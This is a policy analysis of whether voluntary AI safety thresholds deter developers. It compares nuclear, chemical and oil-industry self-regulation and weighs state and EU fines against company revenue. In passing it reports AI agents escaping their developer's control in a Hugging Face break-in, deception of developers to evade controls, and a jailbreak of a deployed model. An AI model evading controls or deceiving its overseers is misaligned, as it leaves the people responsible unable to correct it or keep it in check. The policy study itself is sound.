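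Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A site with a 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, in front of everyone at the conference.

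A poor inspection cost a company money as well as embarrassing it, even if no accident followed. The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer, which they owned together. It could see the grades and charged less for sites with top grades. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

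INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a reactor shut down. INPO kept its grades secret from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how INPO and the NRC worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO sent more letters and scheduled more inspections. Its concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case gave INPO a reputation for power, but its warnings had not been enough to fix the plant, and a regulator had to close it.

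The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies, because there was no group of American nuclear companies outside INPO to compare with, and federal regulation and reactor technology were also changing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

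Drawing on Rees, King and Lenox explain that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish companies that cheated. INPO and the NRC still work together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

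In the first section's inequality, INPO's inspections raised *p*, the chance of detection, and the insurer and the NRC raised *q*, the chance of a response. Responsible Care did little to raise either, because companies graded themselves and the association expelled nobody.

### What happens when the regulator holds back?

Many of the same oil companies drill offshore in both American and European waters, which allows a rough comparison between regulators. From 2004 to 2009, according to the commission, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture. Conditions at sea may also differ, but the overlap in companies makes it hard to blame the gap simply on careless ones.

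In the United States, regulators relied heavily on safety standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to require only what almost every company could already meet. The institute also spent years resisting a rule requiring every offshore operator to adopt a full safety management system. The government announced such a rule only after the 2010 spill.

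The commission gives two more examples of regulators that relied on voluntary promises. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Environmental regulators held back from controlling coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, while power companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

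These examples came from an inquiry into a disaster, which had no reason to list voluntary schemes that worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often such schemes fail. But they show that a promise can make things worse if a regulator reduces its oversight because of it.

### What do the scores for AI companies measure?

Researchers can't yet repeat the chemical studies for AI because developers don't all report comparable figures on how dangerous their models are or how well they guard those models. Researchers have had to score what companies choose to publish instead.

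In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had let outsiders test its models and whether it limited access to the weights to relevant staff. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence.

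The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored any points. This matters for thresholds because secure storage was one of the developer's two main duties in Karnofsky's example of the amateur and the weapon.

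A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence for only one commitment, on public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Points rest on the companies' own accounts, so they don't prove good behaviour. Even a company that plainly kept a promise might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did to fulfil a promise within about six months of making it.

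The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). By that December, four companies had joined the original 16, but METR counted only 12 published frameworks. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published one, and the agreement set no penalty for this. By METR's reading, the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contained no capability thresholds.

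Companies may also promise very little in the frameworks they publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice written in any of the 12 frameworks.

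| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap was widest for governance, where companies could copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for new research. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

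Low scores are partly to be expected when a young field is measured against industries with decades of practice. The study also measured what companies had written, not what they did or how well they did it. A developer that promised ten precautions and took three would score higher than a more trustworthy one that promised three and took them all. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% describes its framework before February 2026, when the company removed its promise to pause.

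The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added when their models reached thresholds in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how companies behave than any of these scores. But this evidence covers two companies over little more than a year, with no comparison group.

### Which industry do AI developers resemble?

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives King's list of features that successful programmes tend to share. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, someone impartial judges whether they comply, and members have a forum for revising the rules. AI developers face some outside pressure and revise their rules often, but they mostly judge their own compliance.

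| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear power | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company, later with visits from peers | INPO and the federal regulator | The developer, with some outsiders it invites |
| What a bad result costs | Little beyond embarrassment | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible closure | Bad publicity, perhaps the loss of staff |
| What a rival gains from one company's failure | Possibly customers | Little | Possibly customers and a technical lead |

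Chemical and nuclear companies both suffered when another company in their industry had an accident, so a shared reputation can't explain why INPO did better. A shared reputation gave chemical companies a reason to set up a programme, but each could enjoy the better image without paying for cleaner plants. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the problem. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent, since an incident at one can bring new laws for all. But they compete much harder than nuclear companies did, and a rival's accident or pause may be an opportunity.

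Like the nuclear companies, the leading AI developers are few and have rare expertise that a government would struggle to match. INPO obtained such expertise by borrowing experts from its members and paying its own staff as much as the industry did. AI developers could do the same for a shared inspectorate similar to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The inspectorate would need regular access. INPO's teams came every two years whether or not anything had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI invited METR's staff in only after a break-in.

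In other ways AI is closer to offshore oil. The commission found several obstacles to oil companies copying INPO. Their technology varied more and changed faster than nuclear technology, they feared revealing trade secrets to inspectors from competitors, and they worried about competition law. All of this applies to AI developers, probably more strongly. The commission still thought the idea was worth trying, as long as the inspectors were separate from the industry's lobbyists and a government regulator stayed in charge.

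A nuclear company also needs the government's permission to build and run a reactor, and the regulator can withhold it. If no regulator has similar power over AI developers, a shared inspectorate could end up like INPO before the Peach Bottom shutdown, writing letters to a company that wasn't fixing its problems. INPO also took about nine years to earn its reputation for power, from its founding in 1979 to the dismissals in 1988, while AI developers now release new models every few months.

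## What penalties does the law now attach, and are they large enough to deter?

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for ignoring its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed laws so similar that the three states' laws set a national standard in practice, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Union's law is broader and carries much larger fines.

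### What counts as an offence

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance.

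SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and decide how to respond when a model reaches them. Reaching a threshold breaks no law, and the developer may still release the model if its framework allows that. The statute gives nobody the power to order a developer to stop. A developer may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. The text seems to let a developer loosen a rule, release a model under the new version, and explain the change weeks later.

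Companies have to report very few incidents. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and this doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of regulation want a lower reporting threshold for this reason.

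New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly the same offences as SB 53 but allows fines of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days.

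The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same fines and the same 72-hour deadline. It also requires a yearly independent third-party audit, which neither of the other states does. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks, among other things, whether the company has followed its framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Skipping the audit is an offence. However, the duties to have a framework and an audit don't start until January 2028.

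New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, but not what the model can do. In Illinois, the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine a provider that refuses. A provider can therefore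 break the law by failing to reduce a risk, even if its own framework permits that risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is reaching a capability threshold an offence? | No | No | No | No, but failing to reduce a systemic risk is |
| Is breaking one's own framework an offence? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Not in itself |
| Is failing to publish or report an offence? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, in stages from 2027 | Yes |
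| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official stop a dangerous model? | No | No | No | Yes, on the EU market |

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

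The EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth. The Commission calculates it from the previous financial year, which makes a big difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, while four at the latest quarter's level would total $68 billion. The table below gives the EU maximum for both totals.

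In the first section's hypothetical case, the early release was worth $200 million to the developer, which faced a 10% chance of a penalty.

| Fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first offence in New York or Illinois) | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
| $3 million (a later offence in New York or Illinois) | 23 minutes | $300,000 |
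| $168 million (EU maximum on revenue of $5.6 billion) | 22 hours | $16.8 million |
| $2.04 billion (EU maximum on revenue of $68 billion) | 11 days | $204 million |

Only the last of these would deter the release, and only by a small margin. The Commission must also consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, so a company would probably expect less than the maximum. The state fines would not deter the release even if punishment were certain, because $1 million is only 0.5% of the gain. California's fines would equal the gain only if the state proved 200 separate violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations.

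The $200 million figure is reasonable. Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week at its third-quarter rate. If a new model would add 5% to sales, a four-week delay would cost about $260 million in revenue.

Lawmakers considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The RAISE Act's original maximums in New York were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100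 million and $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The state laws do more to raise the chance of detection than to increase the penalties. They require companies to put their rules in writing and tell the state about risks from models they use only internally, and from 2028 auditors will check compliance in Illinois. This has some deterrent value, since criminologists find that the certainty of being caught deters better than the severity of the punishment. But if the fine were trivial, a release would still be profitable even if detection were certain, unless the finding drove away customers or staff.

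SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose two developers find the same danger in their models and both keep training. One had promised to stop training until it could meet a named security standard, and the other had promised to "consider" a pause. The attorney general would have a clear case against the first and almost none against the second.

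A fine worth eight minutes of revenue is a weak deterrent on its own. Companies probably worry more about the headlines if a court finds that they broke a safety law, and that plaintiffs in other lawsuits might cite their promises against them.

An early dispute showed that loose wording can give a company room to contest an alleged violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

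It is hard to show that the law has made companies' promises vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in frameworks written before SB 53 took effect. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the company gave reasons other than the law, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law was the cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written documents to comply with the law that are separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. If the compliance document is the company's "frontier AI framework" in the legal sense, breaking a promise that appears only in the better-known policy is not an offence under that clause. The ban on false statements would still apply if the company falsely claimed to have kept the promise.

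When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. This is reasonable, because a company that can put its more ambitious promises outside the legal document has less reason to delete them. But whatever the company intended, the arrangement also leaves the attorney general largely unable to enforce those promises. It would be more suspicious if a company moved a specific promise out of the legal document while still advertising it in the voluntary one.

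### Lawsuits under older laws

The most serious legal action so far does not depend on thresholds. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair and deceptive business practices. He argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. That argument gives every developer's lawyers another reason to advise against making specific safety promises.

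Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and the state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

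The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta's office alleges at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If each were one violation, the fines would come to $200,000. If the court instead counted each customer misled by false assurances, a million such customers would bring the fines to $2.5 billion.

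OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. It says it has investigated the problem openly and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right about this, even a government with subpoena power has had trouble finding out what happened inside the company.

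General laws can produce very large penalties. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion and accept an independent auditor to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms had harmed children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The maximum payment is 17,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, but the settlement followed years of litigation over harm that, according to the states, had already happened. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month has to guess whether anyone will be hurt, whether a state will sue and how a court will rule several years later.

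Florida is trying to act sooner, through a lawsuit. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's risks to the public, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and court orders against the company, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By September the state was also trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge agreed, Florida would gain a power to stop development that none of the three state AI laws provides.

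The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, so it evidently takes the threat seriously. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of President Trump's new task force on AI, and the White House has relied on developers to police themselves voluntarily. Companies may reasonably doubt how far the commission will go.

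### A federal stop that no threshold triggered

Federal testing of new models is voluntary. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to unreleased models (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

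The testing centre receives $10 million a year, about what Anthropic takes in every 78 minutes. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on model safety with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the accord as one of several voluntary measures. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

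Yet the administration had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts how Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify it. The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it removed public access everywhere. The Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak. That month OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations, at the White House's request.

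Losing its newest products for about two weeks must have cost Anthropic far more than any state fine. But the controls had nothing to do with a published threshold, and Anthropic could not have known beforehand which jailbreak would trigger them. Dean Ball, previously the main author of the administration's AI plan and about to join OpenAI, complained that its requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself." Fear of an unpredictable government may make companies more careful in general, but it may also lead them to cultivate officials, and it doesn't help them decide which safeguard to finish before a release.

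### Proposals for a legal power to stop

California may create a similar power with clearer rules. In November a state agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations it prepared with a panel of four outside experts. The recommendations would let officials order a company to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

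Such an order would cost a developer far more than the current fines. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If the halted model accounted for half of that, a three-day order would cost Anthropic about $277 million, more than the release in the example was worth. A month-long order would cost $2.8 billion, so even a 10% chance of one would outweigh the gain from the release.

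However, officials could issue an order only if they could show that catastrophe was close, even if a developer had crossed a threshold and released a model without its promised safeguards. Other recommendations would do more to enforce ordinary promises. The state would set minimum standards, which would weaken companies' incentive to make vague promises, and would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

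The panel also wanted California to license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to fear from writing a harsh report. The panel's proposals are not binding unless the legislature acts, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

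A proposed California ballot measure came closer to giving a capability threshold legal force. Under the version summarised by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would set criteria for "AI capability expansions", companies would notify it of these expansions, and it could delay them in limited circumstances.

At the federal level, Amodei's November plan would let the government block risky training and place evaluators inside the leading companies. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the law would set this delay, a company could not avoid it by rewriting its own policy. Amodei had already proposed in June letting governments block dangerous releases after mandatory outside tests.

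Two other appeals are international. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. Neither explains in detail who would order a stop or how.

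### The case against stopping powers

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Inspections and safety reports cost a rich company relatively little and might keep out a poorer rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, which fits this suspicion because the bill's fines could hardly hurt them.

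The charge is less convincing against the stronger proposals. The three state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from those duties. A compulsory wait after building a much stronger model would first delay the leading company, giving others time to catch up. A power to block training could also hurt Anthropic as much as its competitors, as the June export controls did. Companies can still lobby over where to draw the line, so Sacks has a point about who should write the details.

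A government could also misuse the power. During the export controls, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to the newest models, without any law or process. Legion LegalTech sued the government because the restrictions had cut off its developers in Canada. Rules on evidence, judicial review and time limits, like those in California's proposal, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

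Foreign competition is the administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown. California can't halt a model in Beijing, and no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a strong argument against a long stop by one country alone, but a weaker one against a stop of a few days while a company fixes a model that has escaped its controls.

Congress could also override the states. A draft bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 200 days could cost $200 million, as much as the release in the example was worth. But for three years the bill would displace state laws on the development of AI models, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Attorneys general could still sue under general consumer protection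 law, as California has done.

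## When does the military tripwire analogy hold for AI thresholds?

People use the word "tripwire" both for a company's promise to stop itself and for a law that lets officials stop the company. The garrison in West Berlin suggests five conditions for using the word accurately. The garrison was meant to deter the Soviet Union, which was separate from the countries that would respond. Everyone would have seen an invasion. The United States could do the Soviet Union great harm. The deaths of American soldiers were supposed to make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. And Soviet leaders had to believe all this.

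A tripwire differs from an ordinary threat because it makes staying out of a conflict difficult. Later researchers doubt this part of Schelling's argument most, since governments have often found ways not to respond. The table applies the five conditions to four kinds of AI threshold.

| | A developer's own threshold | One shared by rival developers | One set by a state that can halt a model | One between states |
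|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the party to be deterred separate from the responder? | No | Yes, though each developer plays both parts | Yes | Yes |
| Can others see the crossing? | Seldom, unless the developer announces it | If a shared auditor tests every model | If inspectors have regular access | Partly, through spying |
| Can the responder impose a cost? | Only if staff, customers or a government step in | Yes, through damages or by ending its own restraint | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only a delay |
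| Is the response hard to call off? | No | Somewhat, if a contract fixes it | Only if the law fixes it | No, because it risks war |
| Does the target have reason to believe in it? | Little | Some, if it will need its rivals' restraint later | Yes, once the state has shown that it can detect and stop | Uncertain |

### A promise to oneself

A developer judges for itself whether it has reached its own threshold. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and only its own judgment could trigger the promise. A military tripwire differs because the defender can respond without the attacker's confirmation, as Western forces could have done if Soviet tanks had entered West Berlin.

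A threshold like this resembles a promise to oneself, which philosophers have long found puzzling. If you promise to lend a friend your car, only the friend can release you, but if you promise yourself that you will stop smoking, you can release yourself, so it is unclear how the promise ever bound you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* calls this the paradox of self-release. Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* argues that people can release themselves and that duties to oneself are still coherent. Even if that is right, it doesn't help with deterrence, because a duty you can waive whenever you like gives you no reason to expect a penalty.

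A developer's threshold isn't exactly like a promise to itself, because the company publishes it and other people rely on it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described Anthropic's scaling policy as core to its safety effort, and understood it to mean that the company would stop building tools it could not control. Normally the people who receive a promise decide whether to release the person who made it, but Anthropic kept that power and used it in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause. A developer can therefore cancel its threshold as easily as a promise to itself.

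In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. The forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* compares the song to the extraordinary breakthroughs and rewards of AI. Ulysses' plan works because he can't untie himself and the crew can't hear the song. At an AI company, the executives, the directors and most of the staff all face the temptation, since they tend to gain when the company does, and they can loosen the thresholds by publishing a new version of the policy. A company that wanted to be bound could give an outside body a veto over any such change.

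A sincere promise may also fail because circumstances change before it has to be kept. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. Two of the problems they identify also affect companies. In the "power shift" problem, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the "type shift" problem, the people in charge may leave or change their minds. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a company's leaders lose their commitment to a safety promise or are replaced by people who never shared it. The chance that the commitment survives four years is then only about 52% (0.85⁴).

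### Could staff, customers and governments be the larger force?

Defenders of voluntary thresholds can reply that the published threshold is the garrison, and the army behind it is the staff, customers and governments who would be angry if the company ignored it. These groups are separate from the company's leaders and can hurt the company. A few dozen resignations among its best researchers might hurt it more than any fine in the state AI laws.

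This is a good reply, but it shows only that a larger force exists. A tripwire also has to connect that force to a particular line, and the concern among people who work on AI is less specific. The researcher David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed in Fortune that for many people it was "just a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. Uneasy employees may resign over a broken threshold, over something else, or not at all. An executive considering whether to ignore a threshold can't predict which they will do, and may reasonably expect most of them to stay.

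The reply becomes much stronger if the outsiders arrange their response beforehand. A customer's contract could end automatically if an independent auditor found that the promised safeguards were missing. Suppose customers with such contracts were worth $500 million to a developer, and the auditor had a 50% chance of catching a breach. The expected loss would be $250 million, more than the $200 million the early release was worth in the first section's example. With automatic termination, the customer also wouldn't have to choose between its principles and a better model on release day. Employees could sign a pledge to leave under stated conditions, and a government could write the threshold into its purchasing rules.

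Arrangements like these would impose an enforced consequence on the developer, which could no longer cancel the threshold alone. But the arrangements would still have to remain effective despite the power shift. A company that expected automated AI research to give it an unbeatable lead might gladly give up $500 million in sales.

### Rivals who watch one another

Competitors understand the tests better than customers do. But the joint pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed is a shared precaution and doesn't by itself punish a developer that ignores its own test result. The other developers would also need a threat, and the simplest is to resume their own work.

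This threat is credible because resuming work is profitable. Whether it deters cheating depends on how much a developer values future rounds. In one version of the two-developer game, a lone deployer gets 5, two developers that pause get 4 each, and two that deploy get 2 each. If the game is repeated and both deploy in every round after either cheats, a developer that cheats in the first round gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in each later round (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, its later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain of 1 when *d* is greater than one-third.

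Most companies care about next year at least a third as much as this year, so repeated dealings could sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the calculation assumes there will always be another round. If a developer thinks one model could win the race permanently, it has no later losses to fear. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in promises between states, which usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings. Carrying out the threat to respond in kind would also be bad for everyone else, because several developers would go ahead without safeguards instead of one.

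A better punishment would hurt a company that cheats without making its rivals less careful. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a regime of AI companies that would work somewhat like a cartel. Members could earn higher prices from governments, get public help with compliance costs, and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The threat of exclusion would give companies a strong reason to respect a shared threshold, but only governments could carry it out.

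### A state that can stop a model

A government is separate from the developer and can impose serious consequences, as the United States did in June 2026 when its export controls took two Anthropic models off the market. The government seemed less able to detect a problem, since officials reportedly learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. The response was also easy to call off, because it depended throughout on officials' judgment.

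Small forces deter mainly when substantial military strength backs them, as it did for the French in Chad but not for the Greeks in Cyprus, where a few hundred extra soldiers would have added little. This suggests that governments setting AI thresholds should focus on demonstrating that they can detect a crossing and stop the model. A regulator with that ability might deter developers with fairly simple thresholds and few staff. Making the thresholds more precise would add little without it.

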